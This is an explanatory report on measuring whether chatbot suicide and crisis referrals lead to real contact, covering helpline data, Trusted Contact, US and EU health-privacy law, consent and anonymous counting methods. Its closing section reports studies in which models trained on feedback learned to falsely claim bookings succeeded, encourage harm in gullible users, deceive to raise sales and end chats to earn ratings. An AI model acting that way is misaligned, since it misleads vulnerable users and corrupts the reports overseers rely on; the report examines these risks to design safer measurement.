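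| Calendar or email entry | Permission to read the calendar or inbox | Someone recorded a booking | A missed appointment | A booking made by phone and never written down |
| Device at the clinic | Constant access to location, and a map of clinics | The phone was there | An errand in the same building | A video appointment |
| Unprompted mention | Saved chats or memory, and software that finds the remark | The user said it happened | A routine session with a therapist they already had | The user never brings it up |

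Call length looks like the most promising automatic signal, but it is hard to get. Android lets an app read the call log if the user agrees, although Google bars most apps in its store from asking. iPhones don't give ordinary apps the call history. The chatbot's operator could place the call through its own system, but then a call to a suicide line would pass through a technology company.

Any cutoff based on call length will misclassify some calls. Suppose 80 of 100 calls reach a counselor. A three-minute cutoff misses 10 short conversations and wrongly counts 8 callers who spent more than three minutes on hold and never reached a counselor. The resulting count of 78 is close to the true 80, but 18 of the 100 calls are misclassified.

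A call timer also misses people who text a service instead of calling. Users of ResourceBot, the automated tool that Coppersmith and colleagues tested, chose texting 81 times and calling 19 times when asked which kind of service they wanted.

Calendar entries are even weaker evidence if the chatbot can write to the calendar, because it may have created them itself. Software should ignore any entry the chatbot made.

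An unprompted remark such as "the counselor I called on Monday told me to stay with my sister" is the best evidence in the table because it describes an exchange with a helper. It is still a self-report, but the user is under less pressure to say yes than when answering a question. The software has to distinguish it from "I've got that appointment on Thursday", which describes a plan. It also has to check that the model didn't prompt the remark a few messages earlier.

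### How many people tap or call

The best published figures come from search engines. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reports on an ad for the US suicide hotline that ran for 16 days in 2019. Google showed it 16,505 times to people searching for suicide-related terms. They clicked it 664 times (4.0%), and the page it opened led to 101 calls (15% of clicks and 0.6% of the times the ad appeared). The paper doesn't say how long the calls lasted or how many a counselor answered.

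Google's own helpline banner was probably above the ad much of the time. A person who skipped the banner and called through the ad would look like someone who had turned down help if the log only recorded taps on the banner.

A second campaign, in Australia in 2022, sent people to a website with personal stories, calming exercises and links to services. In the first campaign, a "conversion", the advertising industry's word for a desired action, was a call to the hotline. In the second, it could also be a download, a click on "get help" or more than two minutes on the website. Onie and colleagues reported 1,419 conversions from 120,881 displays, 1.91 times the rate of the first campaign, but because the definition was broader, the higher rate isn't evidence that more people called anyone.

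*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, found even fewer clicks on a warning that Google shows to people who appear to be looking for such material. In February 2025, Google rewrote the warning for 11 regions to put therapeutic services first. On average, people clicked a button for one of these services 0.73% of the time. This rate is a poor guide to what a suicidal chatbot user would do, because the people who saw the warning had obvious reasons to fear leaving a trace, and some had only been following a news story.

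For chatbots, the main figure comes from a company press release. Wysa's *AI Detects 82% of Mental Health App Users in Crisis* (2024) describes anonymous data from 19,000 users of its mental health app, 5.2% of whom had a crisis on the app within a year. Of the people with a confirmed crisis, 2.4% chose to call a helpline after the app repeatedly encouraged them to. If both percentages refer to people, that is about two dozen callers of roughly a thousand. Far more of those in crisis used the app's safety plan (49.2%) or grounding exercises (46.6%).

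Wysa doesn't explain how it identified a call. If it counted only choices made inside the app, it missed people who dialed the number themselves. The release says the app later checks whether users made contact, but gives no results from those checks.

These rates can't be ranked against each other because Wysa divided by the number of people in crisis, while the ad campaigns divided by the number of times an ad was shown, and one person can see an ad several times. Still, the rates suggest that most people who see a crisis number don't call it through the link provided.

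Changes in a helpline's total number of calls can reflect people who call without tapping a link. Onie and colleagues cite American reports that search banners had sometimes increased calls to the hotline by 10%. Measuring this total doesn't require tracking individual users, but a news story or a celebrity's death in the same week could also raise it.

### What helplines hear from callers

Some helplines now hear about chatbots from callers. Gabrielle Shaw, chief executive of Britain's National Association for People Abused in Childhood, told The Guardian that over the previous six to 12 months some callers had said ChatGPT directed them to seek help. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* repeats her account. The South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026) reports that people increasingly call Tele-MANAS, the Indian government's helpline,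 after talking to a chatbot.

These accounts are better evidence of contact than taps, because someone at the helpline heard the caller mention the chatbot. They make it very likely that some chatbot referrals work, but they don't show how many, since neither article gives a count of such callers. A caller who talked to a chatbot first may also have phoned because it was useless, not because it referred them.

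A helpline could ask a random sample of callers, at the end of the call, what led them to call. If 30 of 1,000 callers named a chatbot, the helpline could estimate that about 3% of its callers came that way, and it wouldn't need their names. To calculate the chatbot's success rate, it would also need the number of people who received the referral, which only the chatbot's operator has. Both figures would have to cover the same region and period. Callers in distress may not want to answer, so counselors should be free to skip the question.

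### Trusted Contact and where OpenAI's knowledge ends

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact goes further than a helpline button because it alerts a particular person. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, an adult with a personal account uses the settings to nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later finds signs of a serious suicide risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. According to OpenAI's announcement, it also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.

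The human reviewers aim to finish in under an hour. If they think the situation may be serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to reach out. It includes no chat details or transcripts.

OpenAI can follow this process up to the moment it sends the message. It says it may keep records of the invitation, such as whether the contact accepted, declined or let it expire. Its published descriptions don't mention checking whether the two people spoke. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask directly about suicide, to try another way if the user doesn't respond, and to agree on a time to check in again. The guide has no step for telling OpenAI what happened.

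An alert doesn't show that the user and the friend talked, because the friend may be asleep or the user may not answer the friend's call. Users can also reach someone without an alert being sent. A user might read ChatGPT's warning, phone their sister at once and tell her everything. If the reviewers then decide that no alert is necessary, OpenAI would have no sign that its feature had worked.

OpenAI could add a "We've talked" button to the alert it sends the user's contact. This would give OpenAI the contact's own report that they talked, which an operator can't get when a chatbot only suggests calling a friend. The contact might press it after small talk or to avoid a reminder, so OpenAI should use it to ask whether they talked about how the user was doing. The button would also give OpenAI new information about both people. OpenAI now says it uses a contact's details only to run and protect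 the feature, so both people should agree to the button when they enroll.

This matters only for people who have turned on Trusted Contact. In September 2026, NPR tested how users would learn about the feature. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A producer who had never used ChatGPT then opened an account, and nothing in the setup mentioned it. When she asked about the feature, ChatGPT said it didn't see one and suggested she was thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after the reporter insisted.

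The test used one new account, and the producer was talking to ChatGPT by voice. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the feature isn't available by voice yet, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The test therefore doesn't show what a distressed person would see while typing. But a new user can go through the whole setup without hearing of the feature, which works best when arranged in advance. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer it to everyone before an emergency.

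Raila also said that OpenAI had seen "good adoption", but gave no numbers. If 1% of ChatGPT's claimed 900 million users had enrolled, OpenAI could fairly call those 9 million people good adoption. But if suicidal users enrolled at the same rate as everyone else, 99% of them would have nobody for ChatGPT to alert. A more useful figure would be the share of users flagged as at serious risk who had a trusted contact.

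### Why taps are easy to inflate

The operator designs the button and the model writes the sentence above it, so together they control much of what makes people tap. *The effect of explicit suicide language in engagement* compared Australian search ads with and without explicit mention of suicide, and found that the explicit wording increased engagement for some searches and reduced it for others. A model trained on taps could learn such differences for each user, even if they were unrelated to who went on to call.

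Cruder methods can also increase taps. Suppose 1,000 users see a small helpline button once, 40 tap it and 6 reach a counselor. The model then starts repeating the referral and asking people to tap before it will continue the conversation, while a designer makes the button fill half the screen. Now 400 people tap and 8 reach a counselor. Taps have risen tenfold, but only two more people have reached a counselor, and many users have learned to press the button just to make it go away. Any accidental calls from the extra taps also take up counselors' time.

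Taps can also fall for irrelevant reasons. In all five pairs of chatbot versions that Nepal and colleagues compared, the newer version stopped recommending outside help after fewer refusals from the user. In the two OpenAI pairs, the newer version persisted through about half as many refusals as the older one. An operator that switched to a newer model might therefore record fewer referrals and taps even if its users were just as willing to call as before.

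Tap counts are still useful for maintenance. If taps on a helpline link drop to zero overnight, the link is probably broken, and an engineer should find out before the next person needs the link.

### What silence can mean

If a user stops talking about suicide after a referral, an operator can't safely conclude that the referral worked, as search data show. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) compared Bing users who clicked a helpline notice with those who didn't. Of those who clicked, 38.6% later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. Some people who didn't click may have dialed the number on the screen, so the comparison can't show whether calling helped.

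Cheng and Yom-Tov also found, to their surprise, that the phrase "kill myself" in a first search predicted fewer searches for suicide methods over the next week. They suggest that these people may have found the information they wanted or already harmed themselves. In a log, either case would look the same as a person who called a counselor and felt better.

Some people recover without contacting anyone. In the ResourceBot follow-up survey, people who hadn't used a crisis service could choose more than one reason why. In 15% of responses they said they had felt better without one, in 42% that they had handled it on their own, and in 46% that they hadn't thought it would help. If these people had been ChatGPT users who stopped typing, OpenAI couldn't have told which of them felt better and which thought a crisis service wouldn't help.

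Trusted Contact is another possible reason for a user to stop mentioning suicide. ChatGPT warns users that it may alert someone, and a user may not want their mother, for example, to know. OpenAI would then see fewer worrying messages, even though the user had become harder to help.

A drop in activity is a fair measure only when the activity is itself the problem, as with searches for abuse material but not messages from a suicidal person. Umbach and colleagues found that Google's new warning reduced further searches for abuse material in the same session by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old one. Reducing these searches on Google was a goal in its own right, even if some people may have continued elsewhere.

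### How much an operator should watch

Automatic signals require the least effort from users, which helps when someone is in crisis. But the signals that come closest to showing contact require the most surveillance. To learn that a phone spent 50 minutes at a psychiatric clinic, an app has to track it everywhere, including visits to a lawyer, a mosque or an ex-husband's house. To find one appointment in an inbox, it has to scan messages from people who never agreed to that. The user who avoided 988 because it had once checked their location would probably stop using a chatbot that did the same.

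For routine use, these drawbacks seem to outweigh what the signals can prove. A location record can't establish that anyone spoke, and it misses video appointments and talks with friends, which a single question to the user can cover. An operator can reasonably keep total counts of displays and taps without a history for each person, and record only whether a user mentions contact unprompted. It should access call logs, inboxes and location only in a study with a small group of consenting volunteers, and health-privacy law may limit even that.

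Platforms should also tell users about milder kinds of logging. Coppersmith and colleagues told participants that the research team might be able to see which crisis service they selected, but not what they said to it. A chatbot could give the same notice in one line beside the call button, so anyone who doesn't want the tap recorded can dial the number themselves.

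## Consent, health-data law and confirming without names

A record confirming that a user reached a clinic, a shelter or an addiction service is sensitive even if it leaves out what they said there, because the name of the service reveals most of what the user would want to hide. If an entry from a women's shelter reads "spoke to a worker, March 3, 10:40", a violent husband who sees it could infer that his wife may be planning to leave. An employer who sees the same entry from a methadone clinic could infer that an employee probably has an opioid addiction.

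### Who may confirm that a person came

In the United States, the rules depend on who holds the record.

| Who holds the record | Main restriction | What it takes to confirm a named user |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic or therapist | HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law | Usually the user's written authorization |
| Facility known only for addiction treatment | Federal rules on substance-use records | Written consent or a court order |
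| Federally funded domestic-violence shelter | Violence Against Women Act | A signed, time-limited release, or a legal mandate |
| Anonymous crisis line | Its own promise to callers | It has no name to look up |
| Friend | Usually none | The friend's willingness to answer |

According to HHS, the US health department, HIPAA applies to health plans, to clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and to providers such as doctors and clinics that send certain transactions electronically. It also applies to their business associates, the companies that handle health information for them. Other companies, including most chatbot operators, don't have to comply.

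A specialist can normally write back to a referring doctor without the patient's written authorization, because HIPAA lets providers share information for treatment. But OpenAI isn't treating someone who asks ChatGPT for help, so a clinic would generally need that authorization to tell OpenAI about a visit. HIPAA would usually stop protecting the confirmation once the clinic had sent it. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, advises that HIPAA likely doesn't apply to health information in a consumer app that no provider or health plan offers.

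An operator can also come under HIPAA by working for a clinic as a business associate. The contract must then specify what the clinic has engaged the operator to do. Sending appointment reminders would easily fit within such a contract, but training a general-purpose chatbot on who attended probably wouldn't.

Addiction services face stricter limits. Under 42 CFR Part 2, the federal rules on substance-use records, a facility publicly known only for addiction care can acknowledge a named patient's presence only with written consent or a court order. Part 2 lets a general hospital acknowledge a patient without either, provided its answer doesn't reveal the addiction. According to eCFR's *Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards* (text in force in August 2026), these limits apply even if the person asking already knows the answer.

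A refusal can also reveal that someone is a patient. The clinic may hand over a copy of the regulations, but it can't say that they protect a particular person's records. If an operator sent 50 names and the clinic answered "no" for 40 and "we can't discuss that" for the other 10, it would have identified those 10 as patients. The clinic has to give the same reply about everyone, and the operator has to record all 50 as unknown.

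### Shelters and crisis lines

Domestic-violence services that receive money under the Violence Against Women Act can't disclose identifying information about people who request, use or are denied their services. A full shelter therefore can't report that it turned someone away, even though her conversation with a worker counts as contact. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on the VAWA Confidentiality Provision* (2017) applies this rule even to the police. A shelter can pass on an officer's message if the person is there, but it can't confirm or deny that she is. It also needs a release before it can contact its own organization's food bank on a client's behalf.

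The ban covers encoded, encrypted or hashed information, as the regulation in eCFR's *General Provisions* also states. Replacing a name with a reference number therefore doesn't solve the problem if the operator can match the number to an account.

Crime-victim services funded under the Victims of Crime Act can't share identifying information to meet any program's evaluation or reporting requirements, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Non-disclosure of confidential or private information*. A related statute, in Counsel Stack's *Protection of personally identifying information by victim service providers*, bars those providers from entering names in the Homeless Management Information System, a database that services use to track people without housing. Shelters covered by that statute probably wouldn't give names to a chatbot company either.

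Many crisis lines let callers stay anonymous, so there is no name to confirm. Looking callers up by phone number would defeat that anonymity, and asking for names just to verify a referral might make some people hang up. By law, a federally funded domestic-violence hotline needs a caller's written release to identify her, even if she has given permission aloud. The Department of Justice suggests that she stay on the line while the worker contacts another organization, so that she can give her own details. The hotline needs no release when she speaks for herself, which is one advantage of self-report.

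### What counts as health data outside the clinic

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) protects health data held by companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. It applies to any information that identifies a person as seeking health care, including inferences software makes from other data. If a user writes "the woman I spoke to yesterday was kind" and a program infers that they called a counselor, the operator has collected health data, even though the user didn't name a service. As Hanson points out, an algorithm's inference that someone is suicidal can also fall under the act.

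An operator needs consent to collect health data for a stated purpose, unless the data is necessary for something the user requested. Someone who asks a chatbot to book an appointment has requested the booking, but not an evaluation of the chatbot's success rate. Sharing the data requires separate consent, with the same exception. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent to collection or sharing.

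The act also covers precise location data that could reasonably suggest an attempt to get care. It forbids anyone to draw a virtual boundary within 2,000 feet of an in-person health care provider to identify or track people seeking care there. The ban makes no exception for users who agree, although the act exempts data from some formally reviewed research. An operator would therefore need legal advice before running even a small location study with volunteers in Washington. The state's attorney general enforces the act through consumer-protection law, according to the office's *Protecting Washingtonians Personal Health Data and Privacy*.

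In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. A confirmed visit to a psychiatrist is health data because it reveals something about the patient's health. The most obvious exception for an operator is explicit consent to a specified purpose, which users must be able to withdraw as easily as they gave it. Another exception protects a person's vital interests, but only when that person is physically or legally unable to consent. It might cover a call to paramedics about an unconscious user, but wouldn't cover a follow-up survey the next week.

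### What BetterHelp paid for sharing sign-ups

The FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online therapy company, concerned signals much like a referral confirmation. In its complaint, which appears in Clym's *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising*, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp sent Facebook automatic records called "Events" when people took certain steps on its sites. In 2020, BetterHelp disclosed to Facebook through these Events that more than 180,000 visitors had become paying users. It included identifiers so that Facebook could match the Events to Facebook accounts.

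The FTC treated even an email address as health information because BetterHelp collected addresses only from people taking steps to get therapy. BetterHelp had hashed the addresses, converting each one into a string of letters and numbers. Hashing would have hidden them from a thief, but Facebook could still match them to its users. In 2017 and 2018, BetterHelp uploaded more than 7 million addresses, and Facebook matched more than 4 million of them. A clinic that sent hashed addresses to a chatbot operator would expose its patients in the same way.

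Disguised labels didn't help much either. BetterHelp used the label "AddToWishlist" to record that someone had been in therapy before, but one of its marketing analysts told a Facebook employee what it meant.

BetterHelp settled in 2023 without admitting the allegations. The FTC announced that the company had to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds and stop sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp also had to limit how long it kept such data and tell the companies that had received it to delete it. The payment equaled about four days of BetterHelp's 2021 revenue, which was over $720 million according to the complaint. The restrictions may have mattered more, since Facebook ads were bringing in 30,000 to 40,000 new users a quarter by then.

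An operator that asked first and only measured its referrals would be in a much better position than BetterHelp, which promised privacy and then used the data to sell subscriptions. So the case doesn't mean every confirmation is unlawful. But the FTC also charged BetterHelp separately with failing to get consent, so an operator can't rely on having made no promises.

### Asking for permission

The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines consent in enough detail to serve as a template, although it binds only BetterHelp. The company must provide a notice, separate from its privacy policy, that explains what information it will collect, why, who will receive it and how to withdraw consent. It can't infer consent from someone closing a window or obtain it through a manipulative design.

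The operator should ask for consent when the user is not in crisis, for example when they set up the chatbot's memory or open the privacy settings. If a crisis comes before the user has decided, the chatbot should make the referral without asking. The operator will lose some confirmations this way, but asking then would make a suicidal person deal with a data-sharing form before reaching a counselor.

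Consent should cover care, evaluation and training separately, so that someone can accept help from a clinic without becoming part of a study.

| Purpose | What the user agrees to | If the user refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "Send my name and number to this clinic so it can book me in." | The user gets the clinic's number and can call it |
| Evaluation | "Let the clinic tell the chatbot company whether I had a first session." | The session goes ahead and nobody reports it |
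| Training | "Use that result to change how the chatbot answers other people." | The result counts only toward the evaluation |

The request about care can come with the referral because it's part of getting help. The other two can wait for a calmer day.

Ticking a consent box in the chatbot won't always be enough for the receiving service. Under the rules for domestic-violence services, the shelter itself must discuss with the client why it might share information, what it would share and who would see it. The release must also state how long it lasts. The chatbot's operator can provide a form, but it can't have this discussion for the shelter.

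Users should be able to withdraw each permission from the same screen where they gave it. In Washington, a company normally has 45 days to act on a deletion request and must pass it on to anyone it shared the data with. If a record was used for evaluation, the operator can delete it and correct later totals. If it was used for training, withdrawal is harder to honor, because deleting the record doesn't remove its influence on the model. The operator could hold each result for 30 days before training on it, and tell users beforehand that a later withdrawal will affect only future training.

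Refusing consent must not affect the help a person gets. A shelter covered by the federal rules can't require people to sign a release to get a bed, and a chatbot should show people the same helpline and transfer button whether or not they consent. Engineers can check this by running identical conversations from accounts that consented and accounts that didn't. The consent request, like the screen that confirms an appointment, should be fixed text that the model can't alter.

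Voluntary consent makes the results less representative. Hanson warns that developers may lose data from the people who matter most for detecting self-harm risk if those people refuse or withdraw. An evaluation would have the same problem, because someone afraid of their family might be less likely both to agree and to call a clinic. An operator should therefore publish the share of users who agreed and not assume that those users' contact rate applies to everyone.

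### Children and shared accounts

When a minor uses a federally funded domestic-violence service, both the child and a parent or guardian normally have to sign the release. If the law lets the child use the service without a parent, the child can sign alone. A parent can't consent if they have abused the child or the child's other parent.

A chatbot operator cannot reliably recognize an abusive parent, and the person behind a linked parent account may be the reason the teenager needs help. Fear of parents finding out also kept many krisenchat users from following up on a recommendation. The safest default is not to collect named confirmations about minors, and never to message a parent only to measure whether the teenager reached help. California's new duty to warn parents of an imminent threat is separate because its purpose is to protect the child.

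Adults can face the same danger at home. A woman asks about a shelter on a tablet she shares with her husband. Two days later he opens the chatbot, and it asks, "Have you talked with a person at the shelter since Monday?" The question itself reveals her plan. A calendar entry, an email receipt or a saved memory could also reveal it.

After a domestic-violence referral, the chatbot should not, by default, ask later whether the user reached help, and the operator should not record the referral's destination in the user's account, because an abuser who shares the device could see it. This also loses information about people who live alone, but the operator can't tell them apart from people who share a device. Consent given from a shared account doesn't remove the risk, since the abuser could have tapped "agree".

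An abuser could also use the operator's records to look for his victim. Washington State gives people the right to see the health data a company holds about them and a list of the third parties that received it. The company has to check who is asking, but he may pass that check if he knows her password. He can't find a referral in the operator's records if the operator kept no record of it.

### Adding noise to the answers

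Randomized response lets an operator estimate how many people made contact without learning for certain whether any particular person did. Stanley Warner proposed the original version in 1965 for survey questions that people might not want to answer honestly. A version for a chatbot could work like this:

1. The user taps yes or no when asked whether they have talked or texted with a person at the destination.
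2. With probability 0.75, the app sends the operator the user's real answer.
3. Otherwise, it ignores the answer and sends yes or no at random, with equal probability.

If *p* is the true share of users who made contact, the expected share of yes answers is 0.75*p* + 0.125. The 0.125 comes from the quarter of users whose answer is random, half of whom send a yes. If 35% of the answers are yes, then *p* = (0.35 − 0.125) / 0.75 = 0.30, so the operator estimates that 30% made contact.

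The noise makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 answers, the standard error (how much the estimate would typically vary by chance between samples) is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) / 0.75, or about 2.0 percentage points, compared with √(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points, for a direct question. The operator would need roughly 1,900 randomized answers to match the precision of 1,000 direct ones.

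A yes no longer proves that someone made contact, but it is still strong evidence. In this example, about 262 of the 300 people who made contact would send a yes, and so would about 88 of the 700 who didn't, so three out of four yes answers would come from people who made contact. A yes is therefore too revealing to leave where a suspicious partner could find it. Sending the real answer only half the time would reduce that share to 56% but raise the standard error to about 3.1 points.

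The app should generate one noisy answer for each referral and reuse it if the operator asks again. If it generated a new noisy answer each week for ten weeks, someone who had made contact would send about nine yes answers and someone who hadn't would send about one, so the operator could easily tell them apart.

Users have to trust the app to add the noise before it sends anything. They could add it themselves by flipping coins, but some people would refuse to give a false yes. If everyone who hadn't made contact said no when the coin flips called for a yes, the 30% estimate would fall to about 18%. Randomization also can't recover the answers of people who ignore the question or correct the answers of people who lie to the app.

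### Counts from the receiving service

A service can also confirm contact by reporting a total. The Department of Justice lets domestic-violence services share aggregate figures that don't identify anyone, so a shelter could take part even though it can't confirm names. The operator would give the same code to everyone it refers to the shelter, and workers would ask callers whether they have a code. Suppose the operator referred 500 people in October and the shelter reported that 62 people with the code had talked to a worker. Then at least 12.4% made contact, assuming the shelter counted each person once and nobody passed the code on. The real share could be higher, since some people would forget the code or prefer not to mention it. Unlike the referral counts that states now require, this total would include only people who got through.

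Small totals can identify someone. If the operator referred only one person in a small town, a count of one confirms that she came. The Department of Justice warns that in rural or homogeneous areas, even race or number of children can identify a victim. A service could withhold totals below ten and combine months or regions until they reach that number. It should also avoid overlapping reports. If the total was 41 through Thursday and 42 through Friday, anyone who knows that a woman was Friday's only new referral can tell that she called.

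The operator can't check a total of 62 against a list of names. Organizations that fund domestic-violence services have the same problem, and the Department of Justice suggests ways to monitor those services without learning who used them. A service can remove identifying details from a random selection of files, or replace names with unrelated case numbers. If the service's confidentiality rules allowed it, an independent auditor could use redacted files to check whether some of the 62 had talked to a worker.

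### One-time anonymous tokens

Tokens would make it harder for a service to invent contacts. They rely on blind signatures, which let a company sign a number without seeing it.

1. When the chatbot makes a referral, the user's phone generates a long random number and disguises it mathematically.
2. The operator signs the disguised number, once for each referral.
3. The phone removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, although the operator has never seen the number itself.
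4. After the user has talked to a worker, the phone gives the signed number, or token, to the service.
5. The service returns its tokens in a monthly batch. The operator checks the signatures, rejects any number it has seen before and counts the rest.

The operator knows that the tokens came from people it referred, but not which people. The service can't add to the count without getting a token from a referred user.

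In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force published the Privacy Pass standards, which let a website check that a visitor has passed a test, such as showing that they aren't a bot, without learning who the visitor is. No chatbot operator or crisis service appears to have used them to confirm referrals.

A caller can't read a token hundreds of characters long to a counselor, so the phone would have to send it in the background. If a receptionist collected tokens at check-in, the operator would count people who left before seeing anyone. The operator could also trace each token to its sender by using a different signing key for each user. It should publish its keys so that outsiders can check that large groups share the same one.

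Shelters would need legal advice before accepting tokens, because the federal rule forbids disclosing information about an individual even in encoded form, and it isn't clear whether that includes a token nobody can trace. Reporting a monthly total is safer.

### What an operator can't do without names

An operator can still compare two versions of a chatbot using anonymous methods. It can randomly assign 1,000 referred users to each version and use a different code or signing key for each group. If 120 people from one group and 150 from the other make contact, the difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5, and knowing their names wouldn't make this comparison more precise.

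Names would help the operator find out what went wrong. If it knows only that 120 of 1,000 people had a recorded contact, it can't tell whether the other 880 got a wrong phone number, spent an hour on hold or never called. It could give separate codes to Spanish speakers or people in one county, but people in smaller groups are easier to identify. Without names, it also can't ask any of the 120 whether the recorded contact really took place.

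The same limitation applies to training, because an operator that doesn't know which conversations led to contact can't reward them individually. A randomized answer can be attached to a single conversation, but one in eight will be wrong, and the operator would have to store a sensitive clue with each chat. It could avoid this by rewarding only named confirmations, but these would come mostly from clinics and rarely from shelters or anonymous crisis lines, so training would reward the model for favoring clinics.

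## What happens when confirmed contact becomes a training reward

When an operator trains a chatbot on confirmations of contact, the chatbot can learn to produce errors that did little harm in an evaluation.

In an invented example, a chatbot has two ways of suggesting a crisis line. After the first, 12 of 100 users speak to a counselor, and the operator's records wrongly show contact for 3 more. After the second, only 8 of 100 do, but the wording makes people think that opening the helpline's website counts as contact, and the records wrongly show contact for 12 more. The operator sees 15 contacts for the first wording and 20 for the second. Training on these records would lead the chatbot to use the second wording more often, along with any other wording that misleads people in the same way.

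### Which errors a model can learn to produce

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for math and programming. It separates random errors, which don't depend on what the model wrote, from systematic errors, which do.

Random errors mainly weaken the training signal. If the records wrongly show contact for a share *a* of users who made none, and miss a share *b* of real contacts, then a real contact raises the expected reward by 1 − *a* − *b*, provided neither share depends on the chatbot's reply. For a survey with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.5, the increase is 0.45, so training still favors real contact, but the signal is less than half as strong as it would be without errors. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model's score on a math test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%,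 compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. Another model, however, collapsed with only 30% reversed.

Systematic errors can do far more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built such errors into the checker for simple arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the word "python" triggered a false pass, the model ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm, because the reward for using it was too low.

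A model doesn't exploit every systematic error in its reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied faulty program tests that were already in use. The faulty tests inflated the training score by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate problems barely changed and false passes didn't become more frequent. The model apparently had no easy way to trigger more of them. A chatbot probably has more opportunity to produce false confirmations, since it talks at length with the person who will later say whether contact happened.

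### The 2024 experiments on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when its reward comes from users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training kept it almost entirely harmless in their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the model toward the replies these users liked, then collected feedback on the new version.

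| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | Hearing that a booking had succeeded | To claim success after the booking tool had failed |
| Advice on a risky choice | Having made the choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
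| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool always returned an error that users couldn't see, and users tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned it. The model learned to lie about the error, act as if nothing had happened, or talk users out of booking. A chatbot that arranges therapy could learn to lie in the same way, and a user who believed it might tell the operator that the therapy had been arranged.

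In a second version of therapy talk, most simulated users gave sensible feedback and only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background text described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm only with those users. Williams and colleagues got similar results when the text didn't mention gullibility, so the model could pick up other cues.

A chatbot rewarded for confirmed contact might learn which users say yes to any question and pressure only them, which a good average can hide. An operator should therefore read conversations from small groups with unusually high confirmation rates, because a random sample of 100 conversations would contain only about two from a 2% minority.

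Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training material, did little to reduce it in therapy conversations, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and instead asked users whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, which the filter was less likely to catch. An operator that blocks false claims of contact should also check whether its chatbot has started discouraging people from trying to reach someone.

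These experiments show that the incentive can work this way, but they don't measure how often it does. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they call the setup for risky choices unrealistic. The models were small by today's standards, but the same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Later work on real users and longer conversations

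Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran similar training with real users of the Meta AI chatbot. Their reward was a heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They trained a separate model to predict which replies would get one. Across ten chatbot versions not trained on this prediction, the model's scores correlated strongly (0.95) with the changes in real hearts.

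They then used the prediction as one of several rewards. The version that gave it the most weight received 28% more hearts, but the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and the model had learned to end chats. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The measure had worked very well for comparing versions, but it produced odd behavior even as a modest part of the reward.

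*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that when Anthropic's Claude risked undermining users' own judgment or control, they rated the conversation (thumbs up or down) more favorably than usual, at least in the short term. A reward based on such ratings could therefore favor a chatbot that people rely on over one that sends them to someone else.

Rewarding a real-world outcome instead of approval can still encourage deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models in simulated competitions for sales, votes and attention. Sales rose 6.3%, but deceptive marketing rose 14.0%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Rewarding confirmed contact carries a similar risk, since a chatbot could get a user to call a counselor by saying something untrue, such as that the counselor will find them a flat.

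Some researchers add a penalty for the unwanted behavior. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) scores each conversation after it ends, rewarding success at the task and subtracting points for deception. This suits referrals, where a false promise in the second message may only affect what the user does after the tenth. But the penalty's effectiveness depends on how well the judge detects deception.

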